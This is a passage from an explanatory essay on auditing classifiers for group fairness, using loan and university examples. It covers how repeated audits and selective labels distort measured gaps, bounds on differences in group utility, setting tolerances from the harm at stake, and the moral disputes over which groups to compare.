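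With the reverse test, an auditor can require every subgroup to pass. This makes a fair classifier more likely to fail, without making it easier for an unfair one to pass. Each comparison with 2,000 people per group has an 87% chance of passing when there is no gap. If ten such comparisons were independent, all ten would pass only about 25% of the time.

Auditing the same classifier repeatedly also makes it more likely to pass by chance. If each audit draws a new sample of 200 people per group and simply compares the measured gap with the tolerance, a classifier with a true gap of 0.10 has a 17% chance of passing each time. Over five audits, its chance of passing at least once is about 60%. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* warns that reusing the same data for several audits also invalidates the usual guarantees. Huang and Hooker want auditors to fix the criterion, tolerance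 and sample design before they look at the data. The developer should also have to report every attempt.

### When nobody sees the true outcome

Lenders observe repayment only for the applicants they approve, so true positive rates, false positive rates and overall error rates remain uncertain even with a larger sample. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that the equal opportunity gap is always zero when an auditor calculates these rates from accepted applicants alone, because everyone in the calculation was accepted. For the bank in the first section, both true positive rates would come out as 1, although they are really 0.72 and 0.80. Using only accepted applicants can also exaggerate a gap. Accuracy among accepted applicants is 0.90 in one group and 0.65 in the other, but among all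 applicants it is 0.82 and 0.81.

The auditor could instead use a model to predict the missing outcomes. Suppose it predicts that 90 refused applicants in each group would have repaid, when the true numbers are 140 in group 0 and 60 in group 1. The estimated true positive rates are 360 ÷ 450, or 0.80, for group 0 and 240 ÷ 330, or 0.73, for group 1. The auditor would conclude that the protected group was worse off by 0.07, when it was really better off by 0.08. The model's predicted repayment rate for refused applicants was only 8 percentage points too low in group 0 and 5 points too high in group 1.

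For overall accuracy, the measured gap equals the true gap plus a bias from the predictions. Valdrighi and colleagues use this to prove that the true gap is within the tolerance if the measured gap and the bias are each at most half the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, each limit is 0.025, but any other two limits that add up to 0.05 would also work. The conditions for equal opportunity are stricter if the model overestimates how many applicants would have repaid.

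The auditor can't observe the bias directly either. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from accepted applicants, giving more weight to those who resemble rejected applicants. This works only if the lender has accepted some applicants of every kind and its decisions didn't depend on anything missing from the records, such as a loan officer's impression at an interview.

A lender can meet both conditions by accepting some applicants at random. If the bank lent to a random 5% of the people it now refuses in group 1, it would make about 32 extra loans and lose $5,000 on each of the roughly 28 that would default. The estimate of the group's true positive rate would still be rough, with a range of about 0.72 to 0.90 for a margin of one standard error.

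Without assumptions about whether refused applicants would have repaid, the data barely narrow the possible gap in true positive rates. The rate in group 0 could be anywhere from 0.375, if all of its refused applicants would have repaid, to 1, if none would have. In group 1, the range is 0.28 to 1. The protected group could therefore be ahead by as much as 0.625 or behind by as much as 0.72. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the related question of whether another algorithm could be fairer without being less accurate, or more accurate without being less fair. An auditor must consider every possible set of values for the missing outcomes and apply the same set to the existing algorithm and its alternatives. Otherwise, one algorithm could look better only because the auditor made more favorable assumptions about it.

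### An upper limit on the utility difference

When every refusal has the same utility, as in the bank example, the utility difference doesn't depend on the missing outcomes. Fadina and Schmidt call this the reduced setting. With U₀ for the utility of a refusal,

UD = (U₁₁ − U₀₁) × PD(Y = 1, Ŷ = 1) + (U₀₁ − U₀) × PD(Ŷ = 1).

The auditor still has to estimate the probabilities. Fadina and Schmidt assume each one lies in a known interval, which could come from sampling or expert opinion. To find the largest possible UD, they use the upper end of each interval for group 0 and the lower end for group 1.

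Their result assumes that both utility contrasts, U₁₁ − U₀₁ and U₀₁ − U₀, are nonnegative. But the second is negative whenever an accepted person who fails is worse off than a refused one, as in their mortgage example (−30,000) and the university example with student debt (−60,000). A higher acceptance rate in group 0 then lowers the second product instead of raising it. Swapping the ends of the intervals for any negative contrast fixes this, with the lower end used for group 0 and the upper end for group 1.

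Suppose every probability in the mortgage example is uncertain by 0.02 in either direction. The shares accepted and repaying are 0.76 and 0.72, and both acceptance rates are 0.80. The original formula gives

150,000 × (0.78 − 0.70) − 30,000 × (0.82 − 0.78) = 10,800,

while the repaired one gives

150,000 × (0.78 − 0.70) − 30,000 × (0.78 − 0.82) = 13,200.

The higher figure is possible, and occurs if group 0 has an acceptance rate of 0.78 and all its borrowers repay, while group 1 has an acceptance rate of 0.82 and 70 of every 100 of its applicants get a mortgage and repay it. An auditor who tolerates a disadvantage of up to 12,000 and uses the original formula would wrongly rule out a disadvantage above that limit.

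Even the repaired limit can be much higher than necessary, because it assumes that every estimate is wrong in the worst direction at once. If the bank's 1,000 applicants per group are a random sample, each probability has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.03. The repaired limit on UD is then $2,850, compared with a measured value of $1,650. The auditor could instead record each applicant's gain or loss in dollars and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups' averages, which runs from about $1,210 to $2,090. The repaired limit is more useful when the auditor has only published ranges or expert estimates, not individual records.

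## Setting the tolerance from the harm at stake

Even an auditor with perfect data has to decide how large a gap to allow. Toolkits and regulators tend to supply a round number, such as a difference of 0.1 or a ratio of 0.8. An auditor could instead decide how much worse off the protected group is allowed to be, then calculate the gap in rates that keeps the harm below that limit. This works only if a small gap in the chosen rate guarantees a small utility difference (UD), the standard group's average utility minus the protected group's.

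### When a small gap in rates means a small gap in harm

If acceptance is worth the same to everyone accepted, UD is the acceptance gap multiplied by that value. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* proves this and two similar results for subgroups, which hold even if acceptance is worth more to some people than to others. Among people whose true outcome is good, the gap in average utility is the gap in true positive rates multiplied by U₁₁ − U₁₀. Among accepted people, it is the gap in success rates multiplied by U₁₁ − U₀₁. At the bank in the first section, 90% of accepted borrowers in the standard group repay, compared with 65% in the other group, and repaying is worth $15,000 more to a borrower than defaulting. The average accepted borrower therefore gains about $3,800 more in the standard group. Neither subgroup result limits UD for the whole group, which includes all the other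 applicants.

For whole groups, equal joint distributions and shared utilities make UD zero. Fadina and Schmidt also consider a looser condition, in which the groups have the same success rate among the accepted and the same failure rate among the refused (the share of refused people whose true outcome would have been bad). If the acceptance gap is then at most ε, they prove that UD is at most

(1 + 2Γ) × ε × K,

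where K is the largest of the three contrasts between utilities in their formula and Γ is the larger of the two matching rates. Their proof multiplies K by the largest of three probability gaps where it needs the sum, but the bound is correct.

We can do better than a bound here. Under the same condition, accepted people have the same average utility in both groups, and so do refused people. The groups differ only in how many of each they contain, so

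UD = (acceptance gap) × (average utility of the accepted − average utility of the refused).

Suppose that in both of the bank's groups, 90% of accepted borrowers repaid and 77% of refused applicants would have defaulted. An accepted borrower would gain $8,500 on average and a refused applicant nothing. With an acceptance gap of 0.03, UD would be $255, while Fadina and Schmidt's bound is $1,260.

But the condition is hard to meet, because the acceptance gap must be at least as large as the gap in base rates when the success and failure rates match across groups. With base rates of 0.50 and 0.30, the bank's acceptance gap would be at least 0.20, and at the rates just given it would be 0.30. The acceptance gap can therefore be small only if the groups have similar base rates.

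A lender can drop the condition on refused applicants if every refusal has the same utility. It doesn't need exactly equal success rates either. Counting utilities from a refusal as zero, we get

UD = (acceptance gap) × (average gain of an accepted person in group 0) + (group 1's acceptance rate) × (U₁₁ − U₀₁) × (gap in success rates).

For the actual bank, the acceptance gap accounts for 0.03 × $8,500, or $255, of the $1,650 total, and the gap in success rates accounts for the other $1,395. Demographic parity measures only the acceptance gap.

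### Equalized odds and base rates

UD is also zero if the groups have equal base rates and the classifier satisfies equalized odds. Fadina and Schmidt prove this with an extra condition, U₀₁ = U₁₀, which means that a borrower who defaults is exactly as well off as a good applicant whom the bank refuses. Few real loans would meet it. It is also unnecessary. Their proof uses the condition to remove the product that contains the acceptance gap, but that gap is already zero, because

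acceptance rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate,

and all three rates on the right are the same in both groups. Every cell of the two tables then matches, so UD is zero whatever the utilities.

Fadina and Schmidt expect this result to apply rarely, since nobody can control base rates. When base rates differ between groups, equalized odds can leave most of the disadvantage in place. If the bank gave group 1 the same true and false positive rates as group 0, UD would fall only from $1,650 to $1,520.

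Requiring demographic parity as well doesn't solve the problem. We can rewrite the acceptance rate as

false positive rate + base rate × (true positive rate − false positive rate).

Two groups with the same error rates but different base rates can have equal acceptance rates only if the last bracket is zero. People who would repay are then no more likely to get a loan than people who would default. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, likewise note that the two criteria are compatible here only if the predictions are independent of the true outcome. The bank would do no better than choosing applicants at random, and random selection would still not make the groups equally well off. If the bank accepted 40% of each group at random, the average applicant would gain $1,000 in group 0 and lose $200 in group 1.

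A tolerance above zero leaves some room for a useful classifier. If the acceptance, true positive and false positive rates may each differ between groups by up to ε, the true positive rate in either group can exceed the false positive rate by at most 2ε divided by the gap in base rates. For the bank, a tolerance of 0.05 allows an excess of 0.50, compared with the current 0.64 in group 0. A tolerance of 0.01 allows only 0.10, which is close to accepting applicants at random.

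### From a tolerable disadvantage to a tolerance

To derive a tolerance, an auditor lists the possible outcomes, values them all in one unit and fixes tau (τ), the largest UD that counts as negligible. The auditor then divides tau by the factor that multiplies the gap in rates. This factor depends on what the auditor knows about the case. All the rows below assume that both groups value outcomes alike.

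| What else holds | Gap to limit | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance is worth the same whatever the true outcome | Acceptance rates | τ ÷ value of acceptance |
| Equal success rates among the accepted and equal failure rates among the refused | Acceptance rates | τ ÷ difference in average utility between accepted and refused people |
| Equal base rates | True and false positive rates | τ ÷ (base rate × size of U₁₁ − U₁₀, plus (1 − base rate) × size of U₀₁ − U₀₀) |
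| Nothing more | Total variation distance | τ ÷ (highest utility − lowest utility) |

Suppose an auditor sets tau at $100 for three decisions: a $400 rebate from an energy company, a loan from the bank, and a place at the university in Fadina and Schmidt's example. A degree from that university is worth $170,000, and dropping out leaves a debt of $60,000. The tolerance applies to acceptance rates for the rebate and to the total variation distance for the loan and the university place.

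| Decision | Range of utilities | Tolerance that keeps UD within $100 | Highest UD at a tolerance of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebate | $400 | 0.25 | $20 |
| Loan | $15,000 | 0.007 | $750 |
| University place | $230,000 | 0.0004 | $11,500 |

No single tolerance suits both the rebate and the university. The rebate's 0.25 would allow a disadvantage of up to $57,500 per university applicant, while an auditor using the university's 0.0004 would fail the energy company over less than 20 cents per customer. An auditor who uses 0.05 in every case in effect sets tau at 5% of whatever a person could gain or lose. That might be defensible, but it means accepting an average loss of $11,500 per applicant while objecting to one of $25 per customer, because a degree is worth more than a rebate.

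The calculation can also show that a target is unrealistic. Even for a single rate near 50%, an auditor would need more than seven million people per group before a 90% confidence interval could fit between -0.0004 and 0.0004. The auditor would have to raise tau or concede that no audit of one university can confirm compliance. In the loan case, no lending rule can meet the tolerance because the base rates differ by 0.20, as in the first section.

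The bank's auditor would do better to divide tau between the two rates that determine UD. With tau at $500, a tolerance of 0.02 on acceptance rates uses up $170, and one of 0.05 on success rates uses up about $280. These amounts depend on the current classifier, so the auditor would have to recalculate them after the bank retrained it. Tau must also reflect how often the decision recurs, since a disadvantage of $20 on a monthly rebate adds up to $240 a year.

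If a model outputs an amount instead of a yes or a no, the tolerance may already be in the right unit. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, limit the distance between two groups' distributions of predictions and let the user set the limit. One of their distances averages the gaps between people at the same rank in each group, such as the two medians. Another takes the largest of these gaps. Suppose a model sets salaries, and the groups differ by $5,000 in the top tenth of ranks and nowhere else. The average gap is $500 and the largest is $5,000. An auditor worried about heavy losses for a few people would limit the largest gap, because a limit on the average can allow a large gap that affects few people.

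### Criteria that measure benefit directly

An auditor who has assigned values to the outcomes could set a criterion for benefits instead of rates. Blandin and Kash (2023), in *Generalizing Group Fairness in Machine Learning via Utilities*, replace the decision in demographic parity with the person's benefit. They regard two versions as viable, one requiring equal average benefits and the other an equal chance of reaching some minimum benefit. They note that a few extreme values could dominate an average, but the reasons they give for focusing on the minimum are consistency and easier comparison with the usual definition.

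The minimum brings back some of the problems of comparing rates. If the bank's applicants must gain something to meet it, 36% of group 0 and 24% of group 1 do. If they only have to avoid losing money, 96% and 87% do. Neither gap would change if a default cost the borrower $50,000 instead of $5,000, but UD would rise from $1,650 to $5,700.

Blandin and Kash's version of equal opportunity is more of an advance. It compares only "qualified" people, meaning those for whom some available decision would be good for both them and the decision-maker. Blandin and Kash describe people who reoffend only if a judge sends them to prison. If a tool predicts that they will reoffend, the judge may imprison them, and their later offence then seems to confirm the prediction. Ordinary equal opportunity excludes these people as unqualified, but Blandin and Kash count them as qualified because releasing them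 would have been better for everyone. However, the auditor has to estimate what would have happened under a different decision, which is at least as hard as estimating whether refused applicants would have repaid.

Other criteria look at how well off the worse-off group is, not at how far it is behind. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* sets out three from political philosophy. Maximin chooses the policy under which the worst-off group does best. Prioritarianism adds up the groups' average utilities but gives the worst-off group extra weight. Sufficientarianism requires every group to reach a minimum. Suppose the bank could choose between these policies:

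| Policy | Average gain, group 0 | Average gain, group 1 | UD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rule | $3,400 | $1,750 | $1,650 |
| Equal but stricter | $1,700 | $1,700 | $0 |
| More loans to good applicants in group 1 | $3,000 | $2,100 | $900 |

A limit of $500 on UD permits only the equal policy, which leaves both groups worse off than the present rule. Maximin selects the last policy. Prioritarianism also selects it if group 1's average gain counts at least 1.15 times as much as group 0's. A minimum of $2,000 also permits only the last policy, but a minimum of $1,500 permits all three.

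The difference matters in the cancer-drug example from Baumann and colleagues. The hospital treats everyone with a better than even chance of avoiding side effects, the point above which the drug does more good than harm. A smaller share of minority patients have such a chance. To equalise treatment rates, the hospital would have to treat minority patients whom the drug would probably harm, or refuse majority patients whom it would probably help, and maximin requires neither.

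These rules can also leave out some harms. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* applies maximin to German credit data, using invented utilities of +10 for a repaid loan, −5 for a default, −1 for a wrongful refusal and 0 for a justified one. The score for each lending policy is the average utility of men or of women, whichever is lower, counting only people who would repay. The gap between men and women did not shrink steadily as the score rose, so a tolerance on the gap would have ranked some policies differently. Because the score excludes defaulters, the −5 never affects it, and a bank could get the highest score by lending to everyone.

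Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove that the best trade-offs between a decision-maker's goals and a wide range of utility-based fairness scores use a separate cutoff for each group. Sometimes the cutoff is an upper limit on the predicted chance of success, so the rule accepts people less likely to succeed and refuses those more likely to. This can happen when the people with the worst prospects gain the most from acceptance. An auditor who considers this unfair to the stronger applicants would need a further rule to prevent it.

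### Disputes over the numbers

All these methods need someone to put a value on outcomes. Weerts and colleagues accept that this is inherently political, but think it is less of a problem when the values concern only the person affected and not society as a whole.

Because only the relative values of the four outcomes matter, auditors can assign 0 and 1 to two of them and ask applicants or experts to place the other two on that scale. In the German credit example, if a justified refusal is 0 and a repaid loan is 1, a default is −0.5 and a wrongful refusal is −0.1.

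The values don't have to be exact either. Just as an auditor can use intervals for uncertain probabilities, the parties can agree on a range for each utility. For the bank, with refusals worth nothing,

UD = 0.12 × (benefit of a repaid loan) + 0.09 × (cost of a default).

If the parties agree only that the benefit is between $5,000 and $15,000 and the cost between zero and $20,000, UD is between $600 and $3,600. The bank fails if tau is $500 and passes if it is $4,000, whichever values within the ranges are right. The parties need to narrow the ranges only if tau is between $600 and $3,600. They don't need numbers to establish that group 1 is worse off at all. They only need to agree that repaying a loan is better than being refused one and no worse than defaulting.

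Ranges help less when the same outcome affects people differently. Weerts and colleagues point out that a job interview is usually worth more to someone who is unemployed. Fadina and Schmidt describe their utilities as common benchmarks that needn't match anyone's experience. They suggest that a fuller analysis could average individual utilities within each group and outcome, which would take much more data. The averages could also shift whenever the classifier changed, because different people would then be in each cell of the table.

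One way to avoid comparing utilities between groups is to have each group judge the decisions by its own values. Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah do this in *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions* by adapting envy-freeness, a criterion from research on dividing resources, to groups. Roughly, no group should prefer the decisions another group received to its own. But a group that has learned to expect little may not envy anyone, so the absence of envy is weak evidence of fairness.

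A more serious worry is that whoever assigns values to the outcomes can change the verdict. Valuing a default at −$500 instead of −$5,000 lowers the bank's UD from $1,650 to $1,245 without changing any lending decisions. With tau at $1,500, the bank then passes instead of failing. Auditors can guard against this by fixing the values before they see the data and by publishing each group's table so that others can try different values.

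A bare epsilon still depends on the values assigned to outcomes, because each standard rate is an average utility with particular values built in. An auditor who passes the bank because its acceptance gap is only 0.03 treats a loan that ends in default as just as good for the borrower as one that is repaid. If the same auditor tolerates a disadvantage of up to $100 and a gap of up to 0.05, the two tolerances are consistent only if a loan is worth at most $2,000.

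This is a good argument against treating epsilon as neutral, but it doesn't show that auditors should replace rates with utilities. People who disagree about what a default costs can still agree that the acceptance rates are 40% and 37%. A UD of $1,650 can look equally firm, but it depends on two disputable guesses. Readers can at least challenge those guesses, whereas few would notice that an acceptance gap contains guesses too.

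### What people are owed

Even if people agreed on the value of every outcome, they would still have to decide whom to compare. The protected group is $1,650 behind among all the bank's applicants but $800 ahead among those who would repay. With tau at $500, the bank fails if every applicant has a claim to equal benefit and passes if only people who would repay have one. This choice is a moral one, and here it matters more than the exact cost of a default.

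Weerts and colleagues argue that such claims depend partly on why the groups differ. Suppose two groups start life with the same potential, and unjust conditions such as poor schools hold one of them back. This injustice supports demographic parity if the decision benefits everyone who receives it, as they assume an interview does for qualified candidates, but not if the benefit depends on the true outcome. In their example, one group is more prone to a deadly disease because it has little access to nutritious food, and the preventive treatment has severe side effects. The difference is unjust, but equalising the rates of diagnosis would deny treatment to people in that group who need it.

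They don't think equalized odds always captures equal benefit either. Suppose wrongly accepting someone and wrongly refusing them have the same utility for that person. A classifier could make only wrong acceptances in one group and only wrong refusals in the other, equally often. It would violate equalized odds even though neither group suffered more from its errors.

In other cases people may have no claim to equal average results. A chapter on private insurance in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* assumes that insurers needn't compensate groups for differences in average risk. It concludes that people with the same predicted risk should have the same average actual risk, whichever group they belong to. Average premiums may then differ between groups, so a positive UD based on premiums would not by itself indicate unfairness.

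Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, object more broadly that all the usual fairness metrics express a single idea, that groups should have similar outcomes when this helps an underprivileged group. When researchers call an accurate prediction "biased" because it reflects a real difference between groups, they present a moral judgement as a statistical finding.

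The objection applies to UD as well. If the bank treated good applicants the same in both groups, and bad applicants the same in both groups, $1,520 of its $1,650 would remain because the base rates differ. An auditor can report this part separately from the other $130. Readers who think a lender should help to correct past injustice can then count the whole sum, and others can count only the $130. This makes the moral judgement explicit, as Poe and El Mestari want, but readers still have to choose which figure to use.

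Under some theories of justice, neither figure is the right measure. In the philosopher Robert Nozick's entitlement theory, even a very unequal distribution is just if it came about through just acquisitions and exchanges. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* acknowledges that it is unclear how a formal fairness criterion could represent this view. Someone who holds it would want to know whether the bank had deceived or coerced an applicant, which neither a gap in rates nor an average gain in dollars shows.
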